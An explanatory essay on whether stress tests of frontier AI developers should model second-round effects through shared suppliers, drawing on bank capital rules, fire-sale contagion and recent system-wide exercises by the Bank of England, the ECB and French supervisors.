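# Should stress tests of frontier AI developers model second-round effects through shared suppliers?

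## What a stress test measures, and what a second-round effect is

A stress test estimates how an institution or a system would fare in a severe but plausible scenario. Bank supervisors have used the method most. Since the United States tested its largest banks in 2009, during a financial crisis, central banks have regularly estimated how much each large bank would lose in a deep recession and whether it could keep lending afterwards. A basic stress test treats each bank separately and measures the first-round effect, which is the harm a shock does directly to each institution before anyone reacts. The second-round effect is the further change, for worse or better, that comes from institutions' reactions and the links between them. When second-round effects make the total harm larger than the first-round harm, economists call this amplification.

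The same distinction could apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer depends on several layers of suppliers. Its models run on specialised chips, the chips are housed in data centres, and the data centres need a large and steady supply of electricity. Chips and data-centre capacity together are called compute. Many developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, the largest of which are known as hyperscalers. Google is both a developer and a hyperscaler. Other firms sell developers training data and software tools, and investors and lenders fund developers long before their models earn the money back. Two developers that rely on the same supplier, site, technology or source of funds have a shared dependency.

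A stress test of frontier AI developers can model only the direct harm to each developer, or it can also model second-round effects that run through shared suppliers. Such a test is easily confused with the more common proposal to test banks that use AI. In that proposal, the bank is the institution under test and AI is one of the things that might go wrong inside it. For instance, many banks might follow similar models and sell the same asset at the same time. When the test is of an AI developer, banks are included only as its customers or lenders. The method still comes from bank stress tests, which start from a bank's capital.

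### Capital and the CET1 ratio

A bank pays for its loans and securities partly with borrowed money, much of it deposits, and partly with its own funds: the money shareholders paid for their shares and the profits the bank has kept. The bank's own funds are its capital. They equal the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against thinking of capital as something a bank "holds" or "sets aside", because capital is a way of funding assets and not itself an asset. (The Bank of England's *What is capital?*, a page for the general public, uses the phrase "set aside" all the same.)

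Capital can absorb losses. Suppose a bank owns 100 and owes 92, so its capital is 8. If borrowers fail to repay 3, the bank owns 97 and still owes 92, so its capital falls to 5. If they fail to repay 9, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. A bank can also fail by running out of cash, because its depositors can often withdraw their money immediately, while its loans are repaid over years. Farag and colleagues point out that each problem can worsen the other: doubts about a bank's capital can lead depositors to withdraw, and the bank may then have to sell assets at a poor price, which reduces its capital further.

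Supervisors do not count all capital as equally good. The top grade is Common Equity Tier 1, or CET1, which consists of common shares, retained earnings and other reserves. That definition appears in the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), a summary of the standards that bank supervisors from many countries have agreed. Nor do they count all assets as equally dangerous. They multiply each asset by a risk weight, low for safe assets and high for risky ones, and add up the results to get risk-weighted assets. The usual yardstick of a bank stress test is then

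CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

A bank with CET1 capital of 8 and risk-weighted assets of 80 has a CET1 ratio of 10%. Analysts give changes in the ratio in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a fall from 10% to 9.5% is 50 basis points.

### From scenario to threshold

A basic test has four steps: write a scenario, project the losses, work out the remaining capital, and compare it with a threshold.

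The scenario has to be severe but plausible. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) combines a 300% rise in gas prices, a 20% fall in world trade, a 5% fall in UK output, unemployment of 8.5%, a 28% fall in UK house prices and a central bank interest rate of 8%. The Bank considered this outcome unlikely, but chose it because it was coherent and severe enough to show whether banks could withstand many different shocks.

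Models then estimate the losses that the scenario would cause. Unemployed people miss card and mortgage payments, companies default, and securities lose value. The Federal Reserve runs data reported by the banks through supervisory models that it has developed or selected, as its *Background* (2026) to its latest test explains. The Bank of England uses the banks' own estimates as well as its own. Banks still earn revenue in a recession, so the supervisor offsets the losses with that revenue before calculating the capital left in each period of the test.

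In the 2026 US stress test, reported in the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), 32 banks together lose $708 billion over nine quarters, $625 billion of it on loans. Their combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then climbs back to 12.7% because revenue over the whole period roughly covers the losses. The low point matters more than the end point, because a bank that runs out of capital partway through fails before the recovery. Results also vary widely between banks. First Citizens drops from 11.2% to 6.7%, the lowest of the 32, while Charles Schwab never goes below 30%.

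Whether 6.7% is good enough depends on the threshold, which the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) calls the "capital hurdle rate". Supervisors may set it at the legal minimum or higher. In the United States, the minimum CET1 ratio is 4.5% for every large bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), each bank must also hold a buffer of at least 2.5%, based partly on its stress-test result, and the banks that matter most to the global system must hold at least another 1%.

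A supervisor can carry out all four steps for one bank without knowing anything about its neighbours.

### Two banks and one bond

Two banks, A and B, each have loans of 80 and hold 20 of the same bond. Each owes its depositors 92, so each has equity, or capital, of 8. Some of A's borrowers default, and A loses 3. A's depositors grow nervous and withdraw money, so A has to sell bonds quickly to pay them. Buyers will take that many bonds only at a lower price, and the price falls by 5%. B's bonds are now worth 19 instead of 20, so B has lost 1, an eighth of its equity, even though it never lent to the borrowers who defaulted.

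| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Equity at the start | 8 | 8 |
| First round: loan losses | −3 | 0 |
| Second round: fall in the bond price | −1 | −1 |
| Equity at the end | 4 | 7 |

Testing the banks separately shows a loss of 3 for A and none for B, but the two banks lose 5 in total. Both results are too low. A loses another 1 on its own bonds, whether it sells them at the new price or keeps them.

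A's sale is a fire sale, which Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics*, define as "a forced sale of an asset at a dislocated price". The seller is forced to sell because it cannot otherwise pay its creditors. The low price hurts everyone else who holds the asset. B has in effect become exposed to A's borrowers, whom it has never dealt with, through a bond unrelated to them. *Fire Sales, Indirect Contagion and Systemic Stress Testing* calls this "indirect exposure", and it does not appear in B's loan book.

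The example makes two assumptions. The first is that B values its bonds at the current market price. *Contagion Accounting* (Aldasoro, Hüser and Kok, 2020) makes the same assumption for assets that banks trade regularly and treats separately those they intend to hold to maturity. If B kept its bonds at cost and never had to sell, its accounts would show no loss. The second assumption is that the bonds' price falls by 5%. If it had fallen by 1%, B would have lost only 0.2. *Contagion Accounting* treats the size of this price response as a critical input to any estimate of the damage.

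Reactions can also soften a shock. A third bank with spare cash might have lent to A, which would then have sold nothing. *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its model of the European financial system, in which institutions with surplus cash lend to those that are short, and only those still short sell assets or redeem fund shares. More capital at A would also have helped, since its depositors would have had less reason to leave. This is the best defence of testing banks one at a time, because if every bank passes a harsh enough test alone, fewer of them will have to sell in a hurry.

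A supervisor testing a single bank can write a fall in bond prices into the scenario, and B would then report a loss. But that fall is the supervisor's guess, and it stays the same whether A sells a little or a lot. A test that models the second round calculates the price from what the banks do. In their introduction to the subject in *Handbook of Financial Stress Testing*, Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues caution that a scenario should not count the initial shock and its knock-on effects twice. This would happen if the supervisor wrote the fire-sale price into the scenario and then let the model produce another fire sale.

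Writers do not all use "first-round" to mean the same thing. Grassi and colleagues use it for losses caused directly by the scenario and "second-round" for losses caused by institutions' responses, as in the table above. Aldasoro and colleagues call the direct impact the "initial loss" and use "first-round" for the subsequent losses of the affected bank's direct counterparties.

### Three ways of being tied together

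A and B held the same bond. Institutions can also have claims on each other or depend on the same supplier, and a test requires different information in each case.

A direct claim exists when one institution owes another money. If B has lent to A and A fails, B loses what it lent. If B instead runs into trouble and calls in its loan, A loses funding it was counting on. Cont and Schaanning (2020), in *Indirect Contagion*, call the first channel counterparty risk and the second funding risk, and note that research and regulation have concentrated on these two. To model either, a supervisor needs a list of who owes what to whom.

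Institutions with common holdings own the same assets, so losses can spread between them through market prices even when neither owes the other anything. To estimate this effect, the supervisor needs to know what every institution holds and how far prices move when one of them sells.

Losses in the 2008 crisis spread through both channels. *System-Wide Financial Stress Testing with Heterogeneous Institutions* (Kleinnijenhuis, Nahai-Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes how falling prices of mortgage-backed securities led to demands that hedge funds post more collateral. The funds sold securities, which pushed prices down further. Lenders began to doubt the banks that held the same securities and withdrew their funding. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, then failed, and its default passed losses directly to hedge funds, banks and money market funds. Because so many kinds of firm were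 involved, the paper proposes a system-wide stress test that covers several kinds of institution together and models how their responses interact.

A common supplier is a different kind of tie because it is operational. Suppose that A and B run their computers in the same rented data centre and a fire shuts it. Both stop serving customers at once, although neither owes the other anything and no price has moved. This is still a first-round effect because the fire hits each firm directly, and a careful test of A alone could include it. The second round starts when both firms look for somewhere else to go. If the only other data centre nearby has room for one of them, separate tests would find that either firm could move there, so both would pass even though one of them will stay shut.

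A bank's financial stress test would need changes to fit a case like this, because it measures harm in money. The Basel Committee asks that stress tests consider operational risks, but for their possible effect on a bank's solvency or liquidity, and the Federal Reserve counts losses from operational failures among a bank's expenses. The calculation includes the financial cost of an outage but not the hours without service. Farmer and colleagues list fuller coverage of non-financial risks among the unsolved problems in stress testing, even for banks.

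AI developers also need a different buffer from the capital that banks hold. Capital can pay for the damage from a fire, but it cannot supply a working data centre the next day. Spare capacity, a second supplier, or software that can move quickly between sites can protect a firm against the loss of a supplier, but none of these has an agreed ratio, as capital does. Price also plays a smaller part than it does in financial markets. An unwanted bond will sell if its price falls far enough, but a full data centre has no more room that day at any price, so somebody has to decide which customer gets the space.

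Developers also have financial ties. An investor who loses heavily on one AI developer may stop funding another, much as a frightened lender does with banks, and bank supervisors' tools need less alteration to test these ties. For chips, buildings and electricity, the test should keep the four steps but replace the CET1 ratio with some measure of the service a developer can still provide.

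## How supervisors moved from testing banks to testing the system

Banks stress-tested their own portfolios before supervisors required it. In the early 1990s J.P. Morgan developed RiskMetrics, a method for estimating a portfolio's "value at risk", which is how much it could lose over a given period with a given probability. For example, a portfolio might have a 5% chance of losing $100 million or more in a month. The international capital rules known as Basel II later required banks to run a version of this test on their market risk and let supervisors demand further tests.

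Demekas (2015), in *Designing Effective Macroprudential Stress Tests*, explains the thinking behind those rules. Banks that fund themselves with insured deposits have an incentive to take excessive risks, so regulators made each bank hold capital against unexpected losses and used stress tests to estimate how large those losses could be. They reasoned that if every bank was sound, the system would be stable too.

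Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, had disputed that last step in 2000, arguing that the approach might "strive for too much and deliver too little". He thought it strove for too much because one bank's failure does limited harm if other banks can take over its lending, and delivered too little because regulators ignored how banks would meet their requirements. If a bank with capital of 8 and risk-weighted assets of 80 loses 2, its capital ratio falls from 10% to 7.5%. It can get back to 10% by raising 2 from shareholders or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to 60. A regulator looking only at this bank has no reason to prefer either. But if most banks cut their assets at the same time, borrowers who lose one lender will struggle to find another.

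The stress tests that central banks and the International Monetary Fund ran before 2008 gave little warning of the crisis. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, concluded in 2012 that stress tests of whole banking systems were poor early-warning devices, though useful for managing a crisis that had already begun. Ignoring second-round effects was only part of the problem. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the US mortgage market, had to hold enough capital to survive a stress test set by their regulator. They kept passing it until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. The regulator had not updated its model of mortgage defaults as lending changed, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. Adding second-round effects would not have corrected either mistake.

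### The 2009 US test

By early 2009 investors could not tell which large American banks were solvent. Supervisors led by the Federal Reserve therefore tested the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, against a recession deeper than most forecasters expected. They estimated that the 19 could lose about $600 billion over 2009 and 2010. In May 2009 they published each bank's results, which showed that ten of the 19 needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital.

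Publication calmed investors partly because the results were bad enough to be credible. More than half the banks, ten in all, had fallen short, and investors could compare the supervisors' loss estimates for each bank with their own. They also knew that the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. Of the ten, only GMAC, a car-finance lender, needed further help from the Treasury.

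Supervisors also set each shortfall in dollars. A bank can reach a target ratio by lending less, as in the example above, but it can't meet a $5 billion target that way and has to find the money. The 2009 test did not model second-round effects, but its design made two of them less likely. Lenders had less reason to withdraw their funding because public money had been promised, and the dollar targets gave banks less reason to shrink their balance sheets.

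European supervisors had less success with publishing their results. In 2010 they tested 91 banks and found that seven fell short, by only €3.5 billion in total. Ireland's largest banks passed, but a few months later the cost of supporting Irish banks pushed the country into an international rescue. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 test in July. By October its lenders had withdrawn and governments were breaking it up. The test had measured whether Dexia had enough capital to absorb losses, but did little to assess whether lenders would keep funding it.

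### The tests that set capital

The United States has tested its large banks every year since 2011. The EU-wide test now usually runs every two years, and the European Central Bank (ECB) applies the same scenario to other banks it supervises. The 2025 round covered 96 euro-area banks, whose combined CET1 ratio fell by 4 percentage points to 12.0% in the adverse scenario, according to Finadium's *ECB stress test shows banks face €628bn losses from severe shock*.

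Both tests normally affect how much capital banks need. The US result helps determine each bank's required buffer, although the 2026 results did not change these buffers because the Federal Reserve voted that February to keep them in place until 2027. The European result informs Pillar 2 guidance, the amount of capital supervisors expect a bank to hold above its legal requirements. Insurance Journal's *Europe's Banks Face 'Unprecedentedly High' Risk of Shocks, ECB Warns* (2025) describes this guidance as a non-binding buffer and reports that it would ease slightly for 2026, with requirements and guidance together steady at 11.2%.

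Neither calculation includes second-round effects in the sense used here. The EU-wide tests usually assume a static balance sheet, as a comparison of methods in the *System-Wide Stress Test Interim Report* (2026) from the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, shows. Under that assumption, a bank ends the test with the same size and mix of assets it started with. In the earlier example of two banks holding the same bond, bank A would never sell, so bank B's loss would never appear.

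The US test comes closer in one respect, because banks with large trading or custody businesses must also absorb the sudden default of their largest counterparty. But the Federal Reserve assumes that default as part of the scenario. It does not model whether the other losses in the test would cause the default, or whether the bank that suffers it would then cause another firm to fail. Giving every bank the same scenario lets supervisors compare banks and spot exposures they have in common. Demekas lists this among the system-wide features that the Federal Reserve itself saw in its tests. However, the test does not model how banks with a common exposure could all sell the same assets and push down their price.

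Grassi and colleagues estimated contagion from the 2025 EU-wide results alongside the official test, and their figures did not set any bank's capital. In 2026 the ECB ran a reverse stress test, which starts from the damage and works back to what might cause it. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026) explains that 110 banks each had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would take 300 basis points off their CET1 ratio. Because the banks used different scenarios, nobody can add up their results to see how the whole system would behave in any one scenario.

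### Why supervisors left reactions out

Demekas calls the traditional method "relatively primitive" because it traces a shock's effect on each bank's capital and assumes very little about how the bank responds. He accepts a static balance sheet as a reasonable shortcut in a one-year test. Over three or five years it becomes a severe handicap, because no bank would leave its balance sheet unchanged for that long while losing money.

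Central banks had begun to build alternatives by 2009. In the Bank of England's RAMSI model, losses lower a bank's liquidity score, which raises its funding costs, and the bank can respond by changing what it owns. In ARNIE, built by Austria's central bank, a bank with less capital finds it harder to borrow, and more expensive borrowing or forced asset sales then reduce its capital further. Supervisors could therefore model at least some reactions years before the system-wide exercises of the 2020s, but they mostly kept these models separate from the calculation that set capital.

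Demekas criticises tests that leave out reactions to a shock, but he also gives a good reason for leaving them out. Supervisors would learn little about the banks from a test that assumed the government would step in. Letting banks assume that they would cut dividends, raise new shares and shed risky loans could also hide how badly the shock had hurt them. He concludes that no stress test should include every reaction, and that how many to include is a matter of judgement. A supervisor setting a bank's capital may well want to know the damage before anyone responds to it, but the same calculation is a poor guide to what happens when all the banks respond at once.

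A 2024 test of insurers by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, shows the gap. In its scenario, many life-insurance customers cash in their policies, and insurers have to pay out €339 billion. Every insurer in the liquidity assessment could meet its needs. But when the ACPR looked at their plans together, it found that the insurers would go from buying a net €93 billion of assets in normal conditions to selling a net €306 billion in a single quarter. Each insurer assumed that it could sell at the scenario's prices.

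The test had no way of calculating how far those prices would have fallen. The ACPR puts the sales at roughly 4% of bond trading volume in the European Economic Area. A market might absorb them if they were spread evenly over three months. The danger is greater if insurers sell the same bonds in the same week, and a quarterly total cannot show whether they would.

### The Bank of England's 2023–24 exercise

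A real case had recently occurred in the market for British government bonds, or gilts. When gilt prices fell sharply in September 2022, British pension funds that had used derivatives and borrowed money to protect themselves against changes in interest rates and inflation had to hand over more collateral at once. Many had to sell gilts to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands for collateral, until the Bank of England stepped in to buy gilts.

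The Bank of England launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario in June 2023, with more than 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, asset managers and other firms. It used transaction records to find the firms that mattered most in sterling bond markets, then scaled up their answers to represent the market. *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report by the Banque de France and the Bank of England for the G7 group of large economies, describes how the Bank chose the shock. It had to be severe enough that most participants would need to act to restore their cash or capital, but no single asset price could move by more than its largest ten-day move in the past.

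The scenario also included the default of a mid-sized hedge fund, which gave the banks a reason to worry about their other clients and drove much of what they said they would do. Without the default, a bank might have reported its losses and assumed it would go on lending as usual.

The exercise then ran in two rounds, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. In Round 1, which began in November 2023, each firm worked out how the shock would affect it and how it would respond. The Bank combined the answers and published its first observations in June 2024. In Round 2, it gave the firms a scenario that took account of their combined planned responses. It published the final report in November 2024.

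Many firms had planned to raise cash through repo, in which a firm sells securities and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a short loan secured on the securities, and it lets pension funds and other investors raise money without giving up their gilts for good. The exercise showed that participants generally overestimated how much new repo funding they could get.

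No firm could have found this out by testing itself more carefully. A fund's plan may be sound if its bank will lend, but the fund does not know how many of the bank's other clients are also relying on it to lend. The Bank of England could compare the borrowers' plans with the lenders'. The two firms in the earlier example that both plan to move to the same spare data centre make the same mistake as the funds.

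Participants also overestimated how much extra initial margin clearing houses would ask for. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, and initial margin is the deposit it takes in case one side fails. Participants therefore expected to need more cash for margin than they would have needed, but also expected to borrow more than they could have. The two errors need not cancel out, since one fund's excess caution doesn't help another fund that is short of cash. But they show that firms planning separately can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

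The gilt market held up fairly well in the Bank's scenario, partly because pension funds' hedging strategies had become more resilient since 2022. The sterling corporate bond market fared worse because there were too few buyers. Several participants afterwards changed their assumptions about how counterparties would behave and began to estimate their cash and collateral needs together. The Bank built models that estimate individual firms' orders to buy and sell gilts and sterling corporate bonds, and improved these models using what it had learned about redemptions from investment funds.

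### The French exercise

The Banque de France, the ACPR and the markets regulator AMF modelled their exercise partly on the British one. They formally opened it in August 2025, although the Banque de France and the Bank of England give October as the launch date. The ACPR's *Why conduct an exercise covering the entire financial system?* lists 25 voluntary participants: five banking groups, nine insurance groups, ten asset managers and a clearing house. The insurers have 66% of the French life-insurance market, and the asset managers reported on 770 funds worth €1.3 trillion.

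One argument for such exercises is that investment funds and other non-banks now play a larger role in finance worldwide. The ACPR points out that this has not happened in France, where domestic non-banks have made up about 30% of the financial sector for 25 years. The better argument for a French test is that many institutions needed cash at the same time in recent episodes, including the gilt crisis and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020.

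The shock lasts ten business days. Markets make half of their final move on the first day and all of it by the second. On the third day the move reaches 125% of its final size, with share prices down 31%, before easing back to 100% by the tenth. The authorities chose this shape because panic and forced selling often push prices too far at first, and demands for collateral are likely to peak at that point. They also gave participants no explanation for the shock. A firm in a real panic seldom knows the cause or whether the government will help, and a firm given an explanation may simply follow the plan it already has for that scenario.

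Official descriptions of the shock's severity differ. The interim report calls it a 1-in-500 event, meaning the worst fortnight in 500. A year has 26 fortnights, so that is about once in 19 years. The ACPR's later page also says roughly every twenty years, but calls it a "1-in-500-year event", which would be far rarer. The G7 report gives 1 in 1,000. The listed price falls are a safer guide to the scenario's severity.

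Participants had to say which assets they would sell, how much and when, whom they would ask for money, and what they expected their counterparties to do. The authorities then check whether the plans fit together. For the second round, which began in June 2026, they tightened the conditions to reflect how much participants had planned to sell and how much the markets could absorb. They also asked how participants would sell their holdings in money market funds, which firms treat almost as cash, and whether their plans to renew their hedges were credible. The system is stabilising if firms' revised plans call for fewer sales, and amplifying the shock if the worse conditions lead them to sell more.

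The exercise has not yet produced a public answer to that question. France has so far provided a detailed method but no measure of amplification. In late July 2026, the ACPR was still consolidating the first-round results and expected to publish a final report by the end of the year.

### The private-markets exercise, and AI as part of the shock

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched another system-wide exercise, this time on private markets. It covers private equity funds, which buy companies, private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the public bond markets, and the banks and investors that fund both. According to the Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario: publication of the stress scenario*, 46 firms are taking part. Milliken and Seers (2026) report in *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* that these include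 17 specialist managers such as Apollo and KKR, whose participation is voluntary because the Bank does not regulate asset managers.

The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) uses a five-year downturn because private assets seldom change hands, so a ten-day shock would reveal little. In the scenario, geopolitical tension breaks up trade and supply chains, British output falls by 4%, inflation peaks at 7% and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%. British shares fall by 35% overall, and those of technology companies by 50%. Heavily indebted companies then have to refinance while lenders are nervous and interest rates are still high.

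In the scenario, investors expect AI to disrupt software and service companies, so shares in the most vulnerable companies fall. Higher energy prices and shortages of key hardware components raise the cost of using AI and slow the development of new models. By the third year, AI has still not produced the productivity gains people expected, which is one reason the recovery is slow.

The Bank of England's exercise includes a hardware shortage that slows AI development everywhere, but only as part of the background. A test of AI developers would use a very similar kind of shock. No AI developer is on the Bank's list of participants, and the exercise does not focus on venture capital or growth equity, the usual sources of money for young technology companies. The Bank assumes that new models arrive more slowly, without asking which developers would get the scarce chips or what the others would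 do.

The Bank planned to share the first-round findings by the end of 2026, hold the second round early in 2027 and then publish a final report. Meanwhile, its interest in AI has grown. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a further test. The headline indicates that this test would examine the financial sector, with AI as a source of stress. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI companies' increasingly complex and circular financing makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another.

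### Exploratory tests and tests with consequences

Only a few supervisors include second-round effects in their stress tests, and they do so in separate exercises that carry no penalty for the firms that take part.

| Exercise | Participants | Consequence for a participant | Second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US annual test, 2026 | 32 banks | Normally feeds into the required capital buffer, but not in 2026 | Not modelled |
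| ECB test, 2025 | 96 banks | Informs capital guidance | Only in a separate analysis |
| Bank of England, 2023–24 | More than 50 firms of several kinds | None | Covered in two rounds |
| France, from 2025 | 25 institutions of several kinds | None | Covered in two rounds; no final results by July 2026 |
| Bank of England, private markets | 46 firms of several kinds | None | Two rounds planned |

System-wide tests carry no penalties, which helps supervisors get honest answers. The ACPR asks firms how they judge one another and whether they would cut a particular counterparty's credit in a crisis. A firm would be unlikely to put that in writing if the answer could raise its own capital requirement or reach the counterparty. The authorities therefore promised to keep the answers confidential and to publish only aggregate results. By contrast, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*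 (2025) published each bank's results in that year's capital test.

Banque de France and the Bank of England warn that firms may check their figures less carefully under this arrangement because the results have no consequences for them. They would want any worrying result verified before a supervisor acted on it. Investors also learn much less from aggregate results than they did in 2009, when they could look up each bank.

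Even with perfect figures, supervisors would find it hard to turn a second-round loss into a capital requirement. In the two-bank example, A's sale of bonds cost B an eighth of its equity. A supervisor could make A hold more capital because it caused the loss, make B hold more because it was exposed to the loss, or instead try to make the bond market deeper. Demekas wrote in 2015 that modellers had made progress in capturing reactions, but had found it much harder to measure each institution's contribution to systemic risk and connect it to existing capital rules.

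The Bank of England's response has so far focused on the market. It used the results of its 2023–24 exercise to argue for a discussion paper on the clearing of gilt repo, the funding that participants had counted on too heavily. In the EU, a group reviewing the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the whole financial system, has recommended that the board run system-wide tests regularly. These tests would use the authorities' own models, so the board could run them often without asking firms for new plans. But they would also depend on the authorities' guesses about what firms would do, and in Britain the firms' own guesses about one another were wrong.

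## How much a first-round-only test misses

Estimates of how much second-round effects add to the direct damage range from under 2% to 100% or more. Much of the difference comes from which actions by institutions each model includes. In some models a bank harms others only by defaulting, while in others banks and funds also sell assets, call in loans or write down what their counterparties owe them.

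The estimate closest to official practice is the one that Grassi and colleagues added to the 2025 EU-wide bank test.

### The ECB's 2025 model

The model covers 96 banks, 21,000 investment funds and the euro area's insurers, which it groups by country. Together they hold €92 trillion in assets. Market prices directly affect 81% of the funds' assets but only 15% of the banks', because banks mostly own loans.

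The calculation starts with the direct damage. Share and bond prices fall at once, and every institution marks down what it owns. Banks also take a quarter of the loan losses and other non-market losses that the official test projects for its first year, because the model covers only about three months. Insurers recover part of their loss, since the value of what they owe policyholders changes too. Investors in funds see poor returns and withdraw money. The model then repeats a cycle:

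1. Institutions record their losses on any counterparty that defaulted in the previous cycle.
2. Institutions with spare cash lend to those that are short.
3. Those still short redeem their shares in other funds or sell securities.
4. The sales push prices down, by an amount that a separate statistical model estimates, and everyone who owns those securities loses money.
5. The model checks for new defaults. A bank defaults if its CET1 ratio falls below 4.5%, and any institution defaults if its liquid assets cannot cover the cash it has to pay out.

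The cycle stops when further losses are close to zero.

The direct shock takes 239 basis points off the banks' CET1 ratio, and the second round takes off another 29, which increases the loss by 12%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion would lose about €2.4 billion in the first round and another €290 million in the second. The extra 29 basis points are only about 7% of the official test's three-year fall of 4 percentage points, though modelling reactions over three years would probably add further second-round losses.

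Investment funds lose the most in both rounds, especially equity funds. Shares fall more than other assets in the scenario, so investors withdraw most heavily from equity funds, which then have to sell shares into a falling market. Insurers have the next largest losses because they own large amounts of fund shares. Among banks, second-round losses are greatest at the largest international banks and at universal banks, which combine ordinary lending with business in financial markets. Custodians lose least, since most of the securities they hold belong to clients. A model of banks alone would miss most of this, because the forced sales come mainly from funds.

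The second-round loss is small compared with the uncertainty in some of the first-round figures. Banks reported hedging about 20% of their market risk on average. If that share were 10 percentage points lower, they would lose another 40 basis points, more than the whole second-round loss. Hedges can also change quickly, so a figure from the end of 2024 may not describe a bank's position when a shock arrives.

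Some of the model's assumptions make the 29 basis points too high and others make it too low. Funds in the model use little of their own cash to pay departing investors, and they cannot suspend withdrawals or charge for them, as some real funds can. These assumptions probably exaggerate forced sales. But the model leaves out clearing houses, which share the cost of a member's default among the surviving members. In 2018, for example, the default of one trader, Einar Aas, used up two-thirds of the default fund at Nasdaq Clearing. In a separate calculation, such losses take an average of 9.7 basis points off banks' CET1 ratios. The calculation triples the losses from an earlier test of clearing houses to match the severity of the bank scenario, so it is only a rough guide.

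Averages can also hide the worst cases. The ECB asked 15 large banks to name their biggest counterparties, and they named 634. About a tenth of these dealt with more than three of the banks, and some dealt with as many as 11. The official method treats each counterparty's default as independent of the others. When Baena and Grassi instead let defaults coincide as often as past market movements suggest, the average loss hardly changed, but the loss at the 95th percentile nearly doubled. Correlation makes several counterparties more likely to fail together, even though each is no more likely to fail than before. Firms that rely on the same supplier are also in danger of failing together.

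### One test result, two different systems

*Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2020) shows why it could be a mistake for a supervisor to allow for reactions with a small safety margin, as they could if reactions always added about 12%. The paper describes a financial system with five building blocks: institutions, the contracts between them, the markets they trade in, the constraints they face (including minimum capital ratios and demands for collateral), and how they behave when a constraint begins to bind.

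They applied this framework to European banks, starting from the losses in the European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2018 EU-wide stress test. They scaled those losses up and down, then simulated how the banks would react. In the standard version, once a bank has used half of its regulatory buffer, it starts to protect itself by selling securities or not renewing loans to other banks. Sales equal to 5% of an asset's total market value lower its price by 5%. The researchers did not know which banks had lent to which, so they ran each case on 100 randomly generated networks that fitted the banks' balance sheets.

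They measured the damage as the average share of banks that fail in a systemic event, meaning one in which at least 5% fail. This measures how severe a crisis would be but not how likely it is.

At half the EBA's losses, testing the banks one at a time shows no failures. When banks react, about 90% fail if each failed bank dumps its assets and defaults on its lenders, but only about 10% fail if failed banks stop operating without harming anyone else. A supervisor with only the single-bank results could not tell which of these cases applied.

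Both versions are deliberate extremes, and the effects of a real bank failure would lie somewhere between them. Even so, they show that a supervisor who quadruples the shock instead of modelling reactions could still underestimate the damage. About 10% of banks fail in the single-bank test with the full EBA losses, compared with about 50% in the model with reactions and disorderly failures, which applies only a quarter of those losses.

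The second finding concerns whether banks are willing to use their buffers. If u is the share of its buffer that a bank is willing to use, the bank starts to react when its capital ratio reaches

minimum ratio + (1 − u) × buffer.

With a minimum of 4.5% and a buffer of 2.5%, a bank unwilling to use any of its buffer reacts at 7%, one willing to use half reacts at 5.75%, and one willing to use it all reacts at 4.5%. The earlier banks react, the more they sell while still sound, and the more of them fail in the model. A buffer therefore offers less protection when a bank is unwilling to use it.

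Their third finding is that single-bank tests can lead regulators to set buffers too low. In one comparison, standard buffers appear to keep the share of failing banks below 10% when the test covers a single bank at a time. When the test includes reactions and disorderly failures, the buffers have to more than double to achieve the same result.

Farmer and colleagues describe their findings as qualitative, and none of these percentages is a forecast. Much of the contagion depends on a rule that the simulated banks must keep capital above 3% of a broad measure of total assets, however risky those assets are. This minimum was not yet in force in most of the EU in 2018. Without the rule, contagion falls substantially, though the general pattern remains.

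Institutions in the ECB model sell when they run short of cash, while banks in the 2020 model also sell to defend their capital ratios when they still have plenty of cash. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 12% and a near-total collapse, along with the disorderly failures and the different ways of measuring damage.

### Losses that spread before anyone defaults

A bank can harm its lenders without missing a payment. If it loses capital, it has less protection against further losses and is more likely to default. Its debts are then worth less, and lenders that value them at market prices record a loss. That loss reduces the lenders' own capital, so their debts lose value too.

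Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the network*, build a stress test on DebtRank, a method that models this process. Suppose that every bank's outside assets, meaning everything except its loans to other banks, lose a fraction r of their value. Bank i then loses the following share of its equity:

hᵢ = min{1, rLᵢ + Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ rLⱼ}.

Here Lᵢ is bank i's outside assets and ℓᵢⱼ is the amount it has lent to bank j, both divided by bank i's equity. The term rLᵢ is bank i's direct loss. The sum adds up its losses on loans to other banks, with each loan to j marked down by the share of equity that j has lost. The minimum is there because a bank cannot lose more than its equity.

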